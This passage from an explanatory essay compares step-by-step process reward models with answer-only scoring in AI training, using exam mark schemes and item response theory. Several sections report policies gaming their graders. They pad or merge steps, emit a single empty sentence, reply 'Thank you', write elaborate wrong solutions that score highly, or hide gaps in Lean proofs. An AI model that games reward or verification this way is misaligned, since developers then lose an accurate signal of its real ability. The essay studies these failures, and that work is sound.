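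A third rule divided each step's score by the number of steps, so a solution's total no longer grew with its length. The policy then learned to put its whole solution into a single step. This increased its reward because the algorithm compared individual steps across all the solutions to a problem. Suppose one solution has ten correct steps, worth 0.1 each, and another has one correct step, worth 1. The average step is then worth about 0.18, so this part of the reward discourages all ten correct steps in the first solution for being below average.

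Padding, splitting and merging cannot raise a score based on an answer key, because none of them changes the answer. However, scoring only the final answer does not give this protection without a key. *ScalePRM* also tried a trained model that judged the final answer but none of the steps. Before the format rules were in place, a policy learned to exploit that model too, after about 400 training steps. Another test rewarded solutions that matched the most common answer among the policy's own 16 attempts, and the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

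### High scores for wrong solutions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 AIME problems without an answer key, using a PRM's scores as the only reward. They did this with two openly available PRMs, one from the developer Skywork and one from Alibaba's Qwen team.

The Skywork PRM estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so the researchers used its score for the last step as the reward. During training, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero and peaked at 3% to 4%.

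To find out what the PRM was rewarding, the researchers took the policy's solutions to the 2025 AIME, which it had not trained on, and reworded them without changing the mathematics. The scores should have dropped if the policy had learned phrases that the PRM favoured, and stayed the same if it had learned better reasoning.

| Solutions to the 2025 AIME | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
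| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the average score by 0.395. Rewording removed 0.169, or 43% of the gain, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style. The other 57% survived rewording, so it must reflect something in the content, though not necessarily good mathematics. The researchers say this PRM encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning.

The 43% is a rough estimate. The researchers compared reworded solutions only from the trained policy, so rewording itself might explain some of the drop. In a separate test, rewording ordinary solutions lowered PRM scores by an average of 0.01 to 0.02, which suggests this effect is small. But that test used PRMs with 7 billion parameters, while the Skywork PRM in the training run had 1.5 billion.

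The separate test also shows why checking a PRM on ordinary solutions can be misleading. A policy in training tries many wordings and repeats whichever ones score well, so it can find phrases that an ordinary rewording would never produce. Someone who saw only the results on ordinary solutions might wrongly conclude that wording hardly affects the scores.

The Qwen PRM is meant to identify the first wrong step, so the researchers used the minimum of its step scores. Within 100 training steps, the policy was earning a perfect score and its accuracy had fallen to zero. It answered every problem with one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Cheng and colleagues proposed taking the minimum to stop policies from padding their solutions, but this rule also gives full marks to text that makes no claims, like the empty prose in the rectangle example.

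A developer could block the empty sentence by requiring a final answer, but that would not have helped with the Skywork PRM, which gave high scores to full-length solutions that were wrong.

The PRMs also missed faults in solutions that no policy had written to fool them. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted unfounded assumptions into solutions, the larger Skywork PRM lowered its score by only 0.15 on average. The Qwen PRM did much better, lowering its score by 0.78, but its score fell by just 0.07 when the researchers deleted the question and left only the solution. An examiner without the question paper could check the algebra in a script but not whether it answered the question. The researchers also searched automatically for strings of text that raise the scores of flawed solutions. Some of these strings worked very well on the smallest PRM but poorly or not at all on the two larger ones.

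Different process reward models (PRMs) seem to have different weaknesses. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) found the same in *EST-PRM* when they tested PRMs by adding steps, reordering them and inserting expressions of confidence.

*Reward Under Attack* doesn't compare its results with a run scored by an answer key, and the policy might not have learned much from such a run. If the policy solved 3% of problems, all 16 solutions in a group would be wrong about 61% of the time, and it would learn nothing from those groups. DeepSeek's early runs with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters also failed to improve on AIME problems. But learning nothing would have left the policy no worse than before, while training with the PRMs taught it to write elaborate wrong solutions or to stop trying to solve the problems.

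### PRMs outside their training data

A PRM can also give bad guidance when no policy has trained against it. Outcome training changes how a model writes. R1-Zero's solutions, for example, include expressions of doubt and fresh starts, and a PRM trained on tidier solutions may score such text inaccurately.

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Qwen PRM on four standard mathematics models and three reasoning models, which think at length before answering. At each step, a model wrote five possible continuations, and the PRM chose the one it scored highest. This raised the standard models' accuracy by as much as 70% in relative terms. It did not help the reasoning models, and in the worst case their accuracy fell by 14%.

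To find an explanation, the researchers examined the PRM's internal features and identified 50 that respond more strongly to the reasoning models' text than to the standard models'. Ten respond to mathematical content or to the way people write about it. The other 40 respond to surface details such as spacing, punctuation and unusual characters. Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the PRM scores reasoning models by their style.

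The accuracy results support this more strongly than the features do. The researchers selected features that distinguish the two kinds of text, which differ in formatting, so many of the features were bound to reflect formatting. To show that these features determine the PRM's scores, the researchers would need a further test, such as switching them off and seeing whether the PRM's choices improve.

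The results may also reflect DeepSeek's point about defining a step. Dontsov and colleagues treated every blank line as the end of a step. That works for a tidy solution with one line of algebra per paragraph, but a reasoning model may develop an idea in one paragraph and drop it in the next. It isn't obvious whether a good grader should mark the first paragraph down for being wrong or credit it as useful exploration, and a grader who checks only the final answer doesn't have to decide.

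It is less clear whether PRMs fail when the subject changes. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that PRMs trained on mathematics chose between programs about as well as PRMs made for programming. *ContextPRM* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most PRMs help a lot in mathematics but much less in other fields. These findings could both be true if programming is closer to mathematics than most subjects are.

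### Would a better step grader fail too?

Supporters of process reward can reply that these experiments tested weak graders. The PRMs in *Reward Under Attack* were small and openly available, the policy was also small, and its only reward was the PRM's score. A school that let inexperienced markers grade a hard exam without an answer key would also get bad results, but that would not be a reason for examiners to stop reading the working.

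The reply is fair for *Reward Under Attack*, but adding an answer key does not solve the problem by itself. Gao and colleagues rewarded right answers, but their policy still learned to pad because the step scores could outweigh the reward for a right answer. Limiting the step scores helped.

Better graders do seem to produce better policies. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that the Qwen PRM passed 69% of the wrong steps in a standard test. They retrained it to make fewer such mistakes, which cut that figure to 47% but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4% to 13%. They then trained a small policy with each version. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the policy trained with the retrained PRM scored 42.5% and the other scored 31.2%. It also did better on two harder tests and slightly worse on another two, and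 neither policy solved any AIME problems.

So the quality of the grader matters, but even the better PRM passed almost half of the wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues show why this kind of mistake is so damaging. Suppose a developer samples many solutions and keeps one that the grader passes. A fraction p of the solutions are good. The grader passes all of these, but it also passes a fraction α of the bad ones. However many solutions the developer samples, the chance of ending up with a good one cannot rise above

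p / (p + (1 − p)α).

If one solution in ten is good and the grader passes 69% of the bad ones, at most about 14% of the solutions it passes are good. If it passes 47% of the bad ones, the limit is still only about 19%. A grader that never passes a bad solution has no such limit, even if it wrongly rejects many good ones, because the developer can keep sampling until one passes.

An accurate answer key is a grader of this kind if a good solution means one with a right answer. But if a good solution means one with sound reasoning, the key has a ceiling too, because it passes correct answers that the reasoning doesn't support, like those Ren and colleagues found.

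The strongest evidence here against answer-only scoring comes from *ScalePRM*, which also documented many exploits. With the format rules in place, a policy trained with its best PRM averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for the same policy trained with an answer key. This PRM had to explain its judgement of each step before giving a verdict, and only the verdict was used as the reward. Training with a version that judged the steps without explaining its judgements gave an average of 44.1%, about the same as training with the answer key.

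The PRM in that experiment had 14 billion parameters, twice as many as the policy, and was trained on judgements from a 32-billion-parameter model. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the larger models' knowledge of mathematics. A developer training the most capable model available would have no stronger model to draw on. Still, at least for a run of this size, the result contradicts DeepSeek's claim that training with a PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking.

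Answer-only scoring also requires somebody to know the answer, a limit its supporters acknowledge. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) objects that training on known answers does not scale easily for this reason. DeepSeek says that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and it had to use trained reward models to make R1 more helpful in general conversation. It used rewards from those models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

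## The case for requiring a right answer and sound reasoning

An answer key accepts right answers reached by bad reasoning, and a step grader can accept careful-looking work that doesn't solve the problem. Developers who hold this view require a solution to pass both checks, hoping that each will reject bad solutions the other accepts.

Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to a problem. Ten are sound, ten reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and 80 are wrong. Checking against an answer key passes 20 solutions, and half of those are sound. A step grader that accepts every sound solution and 47% of the rest would pass about 52, of which 19% are sound. About 15 solutions would pass both checks, and 68% of those are sound. This assumes that the step grader catches bad reasoning as often when the answer is right as when it is wrong, which may be optimistic.

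### Exam rules on unsupported answers

The Higher, Scotland's main school qualification for university entry, is much stricter than the GCSE about answers without working. Under the marking instructions in Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics Higher* (2026), "a correct answer with no working receives no mark" unless the instructions for that question make an exception. A candidate who wrote only "6" for the rectangle would get no marks under this rule.

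One exception is a three-mark question that asks candidates to rewrite 2x² + 20x + 3 in the form p(x + q)² + r. A candidate who writes only 2(x + 5)² − 47 gets two marks. Multiplying this out to check that it matches the original earns the third, although the candidate still hasn't shown where the answer came from. Here the check is as good as a derivation because it proves that the two expressions are equal.

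In A-level maths, which pupils in England usually take at 18, AQA's *A-level Mathematics 7357/1 Paper 1 Mark scheme* (2023) gives full marks for a correct answer with no working if a candidate could reasonably get it without showing any and is very unlikely to get it by a wrong method. Otherwise, examiners need evidence of a correct method before they give any marks, unless the question only asks for a result or a calculator can solve it directly.

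AQA also makes some marks depend on others. In one question, the equation 2 log₁₀ x = log₁₀ 4 + log₁₀(x + 8) leads to a quadratic with roots 8 and −4. Examiners can give the mark for x = 8 only to candidates who have earned all three method marks, so a candidate who found 8 by trying numbers would not get it. The fifth mark, for explaining why −4 is not a solution, requires the other four.

Other examiners decide case by case. For a question about an invasive species on the American AP Calculus exam, the College Board's *AP® Calculus AB/BC 2025 Scoring Guidelines* (2025) gave a point for the correct average area with or without supporting work, but required supporting work for the time at which the area was greatest.

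Unlike most gated rewards for AI models, all these rules still give marks for good working that ends in a wrong answer.

### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Before combining step scores with answers, a developer has to stop good steps from making up for bad ones. The minimum rule that Cheng and colleagues propose does this, and their training method, PURE, applies it to individual steps. While ordinary reinforcement learning adds later scores to a step's credit, PURE gives the step the lowest score from that step onward. Steps after the worst one get no credit.

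For example, suppose a PRM gives three steps the scores 0.9, −0.6 and 0.6, where a negative score means that the step is wrong.

| Step | PRM score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the next step's score fully offsets the wrong step's penalty. If the policy adds two sentences of planning at the start, each scoring 0.9, the sum rises from 0.9 to 2.7. The minimum stays at −0.6, so the padding doesn't increase the reward when the reward is the lowest step score.

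Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on OpenAI's human step labels and used it to train three models. When the reward summed the step scores, a model with 7 billion parameters collapsed after 25 training steps, even if the reward also included right answers. Its average on five mathematics tests fell from 39.5% before training to about 30%. When the reward used the lowest step score instead, with no answer key, the same model averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% it reached with an answer key alone. On one of the tests, it matched the accuracy of answer-key training in about 30% as many training steps.

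However, these are scores for the best version saved during each run, and every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed. One failed at step 270. The policy learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The PRM scored each step without the text that came after it, so the score could not reflect that no solution followed.

The researchers then added a reward for right answers on about 800 of the 8,000 problems. Training stayed stable and the average score rose to 53.3%. That was five points higher than with the answer key alone, but most of the difference came from one test of 40 problems, on which the model solved nine more. The other two models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points over the answer key alone, so the combination probably helps, though perhaps by less than five points.

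The combination can also fail when both scores have the same weakness. In another run, the researchers doubled the weight on the step scores. After about 360 training steps, the policy started to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted. The PRM didn't catch them either, because its training data contained nothing like them. Training collapsed within five steps. Giving these solutions a reward of zero didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the researchers' detector missed.

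### Step rewards that cancel out

Another approach, potential-based shaping, keeps the answer as the only goal and uses step scores just to help the policy reach it. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999. The developer gives each partial solution s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it looks. A step that turns s into s′ then earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of any reward for the answer. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, unless it is set to 1.

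Suppose the question alone has a potential of 0.3, and the potential then goes to 0.6, 0.2 and finally 0 when the solution is finished. With γ = 1, the three steps earn 0.3, −0.4 and −0.2. The second step loses the most, which shows the policy where the solution went wrong. The total is

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀ = −0.3.

The potentials in between cancel, however many steps there are. If every finished solution has a potential of 0, every solution to the problem loses the same 0.3, so their ranking depends only on the answer reward. The step rewards therefore don't change which policy is best.

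*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) gets the same guarantee more simply, by subtracting a solution's average step score from each of its step scores. The scores 0.9, −0.6 and 0.6 average 0.3, so they become 0.6, −0.9 and 0.3, which add up to zero. Padding changes the average, but the total is still zero.

Forbes and colleagues checked this on about 84,000 existing solutions to questions in many subjects, each with step labels and a record of whether the answer was right. When they added the raw step labels to the answer reward, 3.2% of the solutions had a wrong answer but the highest total for their question. The figure was 13.5% with the method of Gao and colleagues, which subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, and zero when the average was subtracted instead. The zero follows from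 the arithmetic, because the step rewards then add up to zero and leave only the answer reward. The test doesn't show whether the adjusted scores help a policy learn, because Forbes and colleagues did not train one.

The guarantee is also a drawback for anyone who wants sound reasoning as well as right answers. The full derivation and the bare trial would get the same total, because both get the same score from the answer key. In the test with raw labels, 44.8% of the solutions had a right answer but scored below the top solution for their question. Forbes and colleagues count these as errors, but some may have had poor working, which should lower their score if the working matters.

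### Tying each step to the outcome

Conditional reward modelling, the method in *Linking Process to Outcome*, also starts from potential-based shaping but gives the step scores more influence. A model estimates h, the chance that a solution goes wrong at a given step if everything before it was right. Multiplying 1 − h across all the steps gives the chance that the whole solution is right. If h is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 for three steps, that chance is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405. Each step's reward is the logarithm of 1 − h, so the three rewards are about −0.1, −0.7 and −0.1. They add up to about −0.9, the logarithm of 0.405. No step's reward can be above zero, so padding a solution with extra steps cannot raise its total.

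The potential here is the logarithm of the estimated chance that the solution is still right. Unlike in the example above, it does not return to zero at the end, so the total reward is the model's estimate for the finished solution. When the developer trains without an answer key, that estimate is the whole reward, and shaping does not prevent a policy from learning to inflate it.

The estimate also shares a weakness with the answer key. The method assumes that a solution with a right answer has no wrong steps, and it trains the reward model on that assumption. An unsupported correct answer, such as the bare trial, would count as an example of sound reasoning.

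In the experiments, the method was harder to game than ordinary PRMs. Policies trained on an ordinary PRM wrote ever longer and more repetitive text, and their accuracy fell as their rewards rose. The policy trained on conditional rewards without an answer key avoided these problems and averaged 48.5% on six mathematics tests. Training with only an answer key gave 43.7%, and combining the two gave 49.7%. Adding the key made little difference, perhaps because the reward model had already learned from known answers to other problems.

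### Checking the grader's complaints

Many mathematics problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to check against a key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade whole proofs for such problems. The model lists any faults and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but it has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs in the same way, and the model's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs.

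This reward gave a grader full credit for scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if the faults the grader listed did not exist. An exam candidate can likewise get the right answer for the wrong reason. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by this model's rating, so the grader needed both a correct score and a sound explanation for full credit.

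The average rating of the grader's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But those ratings came from the second model, which the grader had been trained to satisfy, so ratings from mathematicians would have been stronger evidence.

The policy also had to assess its own proofs. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus up to 0.24 for an accurate self-assessment. If it wrote a proof worth 0.5, accurately admitting the faults could bring its reward to 0.62, while claiming the proof was perfect would bring at most 0.50. The researchers found that without this training, a model asked to check its own proof tended to call it correct even when the grader could easily find faults.

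The model ran a long search, in which it wrote many proofs of each problem and graded each proof 64 times. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked the final proofs, so these results do not depend on the model's own grading.

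The second model protects good proofs from false complaints, but it cannot find faults that the grader missed. To catch these, Shao and colleagues graded each proof many times and accepted the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported. If a single grading misses a fault 30% of the time, and the misses are independent, the chance that eight gradings all miss it is less than 1 in 10,000. But repetition won't help with a kind of fault that the grader never recognises.

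### When a computer checks every step

Proof assistants such as Lean apply the strictest form of step grading. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and what came before. A finished proof either passes or fails, so a model cannot earn credit with confident wording or padding.

This makes Lean an unusually good grader, but someone still has to check that the statement proved matches the problem. If the bare trial were written as a proof that 6 × 4 = 24, Lean would accept it, even though it would not show that a rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 24 has a longer side of 6.

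Something similar happened with real research in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. According to a passage from the mathematics blog Xena, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), the main theorem in the accompanying code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. That corollary is an impressive result, but checking it does not check the proof of the full conjecture. According to the same passage, there are about 38 cases, among 290 theorems with Lean code, in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

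Even when the formal statement is right, the proof Lean checks may not correspond to the one people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but anyone who wants to rely on the written argument has to check it separately. They also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is harder than any computational problem.

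Lee's *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026) explains that a proof assistant establishes a statement relative to the axioms and assumptions that the proof uses. An author could add the hard part as an axiom, or use the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a gap for the time being. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends several tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, and notes that nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's release. Lean itself has also had a soundness bug.

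A developer who uses Lean as a reward can prevent much of this by fixing the statement in advance and banning new axioms and gaps in the proof. The model then cannot choose an easier theorem or assume the result. People still have to check that the statement is the one they want, but that is usually much less work than checking the proof.

### What it costs to require both

All these methods still need a trusted result. Withholding reward unless the final answer is right requires a known answer to every problem. PURE worked best with known answers to a tenth of the problems, and conditional reward modelling needed answers only to train the reward model. Shao and colleagues replaced human scores with automatic ones in their last two rounds of training, but they had trained their first grading models on experts' scores. Lean can check a proof without a known proof to compare it with, but it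 needs a correct formal statement of the problem, which is hard to write for most tasks outside mathematics and programming.

The minimum has another cost, because one wrongly marked step can sink a whole solution. The two PRMs that Agrawal and colleagues compared wrongly rejected 4% and 13% of correct steps. If those mistakes were independent, the chance that a correct solution would get through without a false alarm would fall quickly with length:

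| Correct steps in the solution | PRM rejects 4% of correct steps | PRM rejects 13% of correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 87% |
| 4 | 85% | 57% |
| 10 | 66% | 25% |
| 30 | 29% | 2% |

The stricter PRM would pass a one-line guess 87% of the time but the four-line derivation only 57% of the time. A policy could therefore learn to show less of its working, which is the opposite of what the developer wants.

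Scottish examiners avoid this problem within a single solution. Candidates build up marks for what they do well, and a trivial error usually costs one mark. But when a candidate makes several attempts with the same strategy and doesn't choose between them, Qualifications Scotland has the examiner mark every attempt and award the lowest mark. A candidate therefore gains nothing by submitting several versions and hoping that one is right.

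Requiring both a right answer and sound reasoning also makes it more likely that every solution in a group fails, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. If 10% of its solutions to a problem are right but only 3% are also sound, the chance that all 16 solutions in a group fail rises from about 19% to 61%. Developers can recover some of the learning signal by giving partial reward to right answers with poor working, as Tu and colleagues do, but this again rewards the policy for guessing.

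## Does partial credit measure ability better?

Partial credit can distinguish between candidates who would get the same mark if only final answers were scored, such as one who made a sign error in the rectangle question and one who didn't know how to start. This should give a better estimate of each candidate's ability. How much better depends on what the extra marks measure and how consistently markers award them.

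Measurement researchers study this with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that relate the chance of each score on a question to the candidate's ability. The simplest, the Rasch model, is for questions marked right or wrong and puts ability and difficulty on the same scale. A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance.

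### Models for questions worth several marks

Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, extended the Rasch model to questions with more than two possible scores. If θ is the candidate's ability, the chance of scoring x marks is

P(X = x) = exp[(θ − δ₁) + (θ − δ₂) + … + (θ − δₓ)] / G.

For a score of 0, the numerator is 1. G is the sum of the numerators for all possible scores, so the probabilities add up to 1. Each δ is a threshold, the ability at which two neighbouring scores are equally likely. At θ = δ₂, for example, a candidate is as likely to score 1 as 2.

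Masters's model assumes that all questions separate strong candidates from weak ones equally well. Muraki, in *A Generalized Partial Credit Model* (1992), dropped this assumption by multiplying each θ − δ by a slope that can differ between questions. The steeper the slope, the more a given difference in ability changes the likely score. Muraki tried both versions on 16 mathematics questions that 3,679 pupils answered in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American survey of school attainment. The version with varying slopes fitted clearly better.

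In *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, Verhelst and Verstralen (2008) show why a threshold should not be read as the difficulty of one step in the solution. They imagine a three-mark question that starts with two steps of arithmetic, adding 1/2 to 0.25 and dividing the result by 0.03. The third step is a square root in one version and a very hard integral in another. Candidates of the same ability might score as follows.

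| Third step | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 10% | 45% | 15% | 30% |
| Hard integral | 10% | 45% | 45% | Almost 0% |

In both versions, half of the candidates who complete the first step also complete the second. Yet the threshold between scores of 1 and 2 is about 1.1 units higher in the version with the square root. Most candidates who complete the second step of that version go on to score 3, so fewer are left with a score of 2. The threshold depends on the whole question because it compares two neighbouring scores.

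Thresholds don't have to be in order, and if the second is lower than the first, the middle score is never the most likely one. On one of Muraki's questions, 64% of pupils got the lowest score, 35% got the highest and only 1% got the score in between. When so few pupils receive partial credit, it adds almost nothing to marking the answer right or wrong.

Sequential models do describe steps, giving the chance of passing each one among candidates who have passed all the earlier ones. The chance of scoring exactly 2 out of 3 is p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃), because a candidate must pass the first two steps and fail the third. These models suit questions where nobody can attempt a step without completing the one before. But mark schemes often award a later mark without the earlier one, as when the bare trial earns the mark for 6 without an equation. Masters's model can handle this because it uses only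 the total and does not assume that candidates pass the steps in order.

Fumiko Samejima's graded response model, from 1969, instead gives the chance of reaching each score or higher. Its boundaries are always in order, because a candidate can't be more likely to score at least 2 than at least 1. Quan and Wang, in *Collapsing or Not?*, prove that if an examiner merges scores, for example by turning everything short of full marks into 0, the merged scores still fit the graded response model but no longer fit Muraki's. Researchers who score one test with and without partial credit therefore can't assume that the same kind of model will describe both sets of scores.

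### When one mistake costs several marks

IRT models usually assume that marks are independent given ability, so among equally able candidates, those who earn one mark should be no more likely than the others to earn another.

Follow-on errors break this assumption if the model treats each mark as a separate question. A candidate who makes the sign slip in the rectangle question gets the wrong roots and so cannot choose 6. Without follow-through credit, the candidate loses two marks for one slip. Another candidate of the same ability who doesn't slip may well get both. So even among candidates of equal ability, those who lose the first mark tend to lose the second too.

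This makes the test look more precise than it is. If two marks are always earned or lost together, they contain only as much information as one. In a test made up entirely of such pairs, counting every mark separately would make the reported margin of error about 30% too small. Process rewards can have a related problem. If a grader fails every line after a mistake, adding up the step scores penalizes that mistake several times.

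Verhelst and Verstralen suggest adding up the marks within each question and modelling only the total. They prove that Masters's model can describe these totals even when the marks within a question depend on one another in complicated ways. The totals for different questions must still be independent, so the method does not help if candidates carry a wrong result from one question into the next. Examiners can also reduce the dependence by giving follow-through credit.

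### A worked example

Fisher information measures how precisely a score estimates ability. The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. Verhelst and Verstralen explain that in Masters's model, the information from a question equals the variance of its score among candidates of a given ability.

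Suppose a two-mark question has thresholds of −1 and 1, and a candidate has an ability of 0. The numerators for scores of 0, 1 and 2 are 1, e and 1, so the chances of those scores are 21.2%, 57.6% and 21.2%. The variance of the score, which equals the information, is 0.424.

Now suppose the examiner gives credit only for full marks. The candidate has a 0.212 chance of getting them, and at this ability the chance rises at a rate of 0.212 per unit of ability. The information from a right-or-wrong score is the square of that rate divided by p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success:

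0.212² / (0.212 × 0.788) = 0.269.

A test that gave only full marks or nothing would need about 58% more of these questions to measure this candidate as precisely.

Marking errors can cancel this advantage. Suppose markers misreport one score in five, whatever the true score. They report a true 0 or 2 as 1, and a true 1 as 0 or 2 equally often. The information from partial credit then falls to 0.253, slightly less than all-or-nothing marking provides with an accurate answer key. With the same pattern of errors, the two methods provide equal information when markers misreport about 18% of scores.

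The thresholds and error rates are hypothetical, so the example illustrates a trade-off and is not an estimate of real marking. The balance also depends on the candidate's ability.

| Ability | Partial credit, no errors | Partial credit, with errors | Full marks or nothing, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.233 | 0.109 | 0.039 |
| 0 | 0.424 | 0.253 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.233 | 0.109 | 0.220 |

Weak candidates hardly ever get full marks, so without partial credit nearly all of them score 0. Partial credit gives about six times as much information about them as all-or-nothing marking does, and almost three times as much even with the errors. Strong candidates usually either get full marks or fall one mark short, so partial credit adds little. With the errors, it gives only half as much information about them as all-or-nothing marking does.

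In AI training, a weak candidate corresponds to a policy that can rarely solve the problem. An answer key then often gives every solution in the group a score of 0, so even an inaccurate step grader might help. On problems that the policy usually solves, the same grader may do more harm than good. The calculation assumes that marking errors are random, but a policy in training can learn which errors raise its reward, as the PRM experiments showed. Partial credit can then be much worse than the table suggests.

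### One test scored both ways

In *Examining how using dichotomous and partial credit scoring models influence…* (2023), May, Koskey and colleagues compared the two methods on a test of 15 word problems taken by 517 American pupils in their sixth year of school. They said they could find no earlier study that had made this comparison with one set of constructed-response questions.

The markers first scored every answer right or wrong, then gave one mark out of two to wrong answers that used a correct strategy. Right answers got full marks under both methods, as they usually do in the GCSE. The study therefore shows what partial credit adds for pupils with wrong answers, but it can't show the benefit of taking marks away from unsupported correct answers.

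Partial credit raised the reliability of the pupils' scores from 0.66 to 0.76. According to the standard formula relating reliability to test length, answer-only scoring would need 24 or 25 questions to match the reliability partial credit achieved with 15. The test was hard, which probably helped partial credit. With answer-only scoring, a pupil of average ability had less than an even chance of success on 13 of the 15 questions. The study doesn't show how inconsistent marking would affect reliability, because the three markers had agreed perfectly in training and then divided the papers between them.

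The higher reliability barely changed which pupils did best. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.917, and all but two pupils fell in the same quarter of the group under both methods. May and colleagues concluded that either method would suit this test, and that the results supported answer-only scoring because it is cheaper and faster.

Both figures make the methods look more alike than they are. The correlation is high partly because the same right answers count in both scores. When comparing the quarters, the researchers allowed for the margin of error in each pupil's estimate, and with only 15 questions those margins were wide.

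Similar totals from the two marking methods are also less reassuring in training than in an exam. Over 15 questions, a pupil who is unlucky on one may be lucky on another. But a policy receives a reward for each solution, so giving a near miss the same score as an empty answer affects what it learns from that problem, even if both methods would rank whole models in the same order.

### More questions instead of more marks

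A candidate who writes one long answer could spend the same time on many short questions. In *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items* (1993), Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer studied how much written answers add to multiple-choice ones. They fitted item response theory (IRT) models to results from the Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry and United States history exams, which American pupils can take for university credit.

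The written sections added little to what the multiple-choice sections showed about candidates' ability. Wang, Drasgow and Liu (2016), who later described the study in *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests*, report that one written answer took as long as 16 multiple-choice questions.

Candidates could choose some of the written questions they answered. Lukhele and colleagues found that these choices alone gave almost as much information about candidates' ability as the marks for their answers.

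These results compare written questions with multiple choice, not two ways of marking the same written answer. They still suggest that an examiner can often measure ability better by asking more questions than by marking a few in more detail. A developer who has plenty of problems with known answers can do something similar when testing a model. Adding problems is less useful in training if they are so hard that the model gets them all wrong.

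Wrong answers can also indicate ability when candidates show no working. Lukhele and colleagues found that the chemistry exam was too difficult for its main purpose, but that taking account of which wrong options candidates chose would partly correct this. Some wrong answers come from better candidates than others, so a scorer can sometimes give partial credit without reading any steps.

### Skills that only written work shows

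All these comparisons measure information about a single ability. If written work requires a separate skill, such as building an argument, a written question could be worth asking even if it gives less information about general ability. Scoring with an answer key would not measure that skill, however many questions it covered.

Researchers test for separate skills with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying abilities that could explain the correlations between scores. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993) used it on the AP computer science and chemistry exams in *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?* They found that the written sections mostly measured the same ability as the multiple-choice sections. Scores on the written questions also correlated with each other slightly more than that shared ability could explain.

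Other studies have found larger differences between formats. Wang and colleagues cite a 1995 analysis by Kadriye Ercikan and Richard Schwarz in which statistical models with two abilities consistently fitted mixed-format tests better than models with one. In economics, William Becker and Carol Johnston found little relationship between multiple-choice and essay results, and concluded that the two formats measure different kinds of knowledge.

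The subject being tested may explain much of this disagreement. Wang and colleagues studied ten AP test forms and calculated the correlation between the multiple-choice and free-response sections, correcting for unreliable scores. Without this correction, imprecise scores would lower the correlation even if both sections measured the same ability. The corrected correlation was about 0.77 in English literature, 0.81 in English language, 0.89 to 0.92 in history and 0.96 in physics. The two sections measured nearly the same thing in physics, but writing about literature seems to require something that multiple-choice questions don't measure.

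The researchers then tested how much a separate written skill would affect candidates' grades. They built a model with one general ability and an extra skill for each question format, and used it to simulate 10,000 candidates for each test. They graded the simulated answers on the five-point AP scale twice, once allowing for the extra skills and once assuming a single ability.

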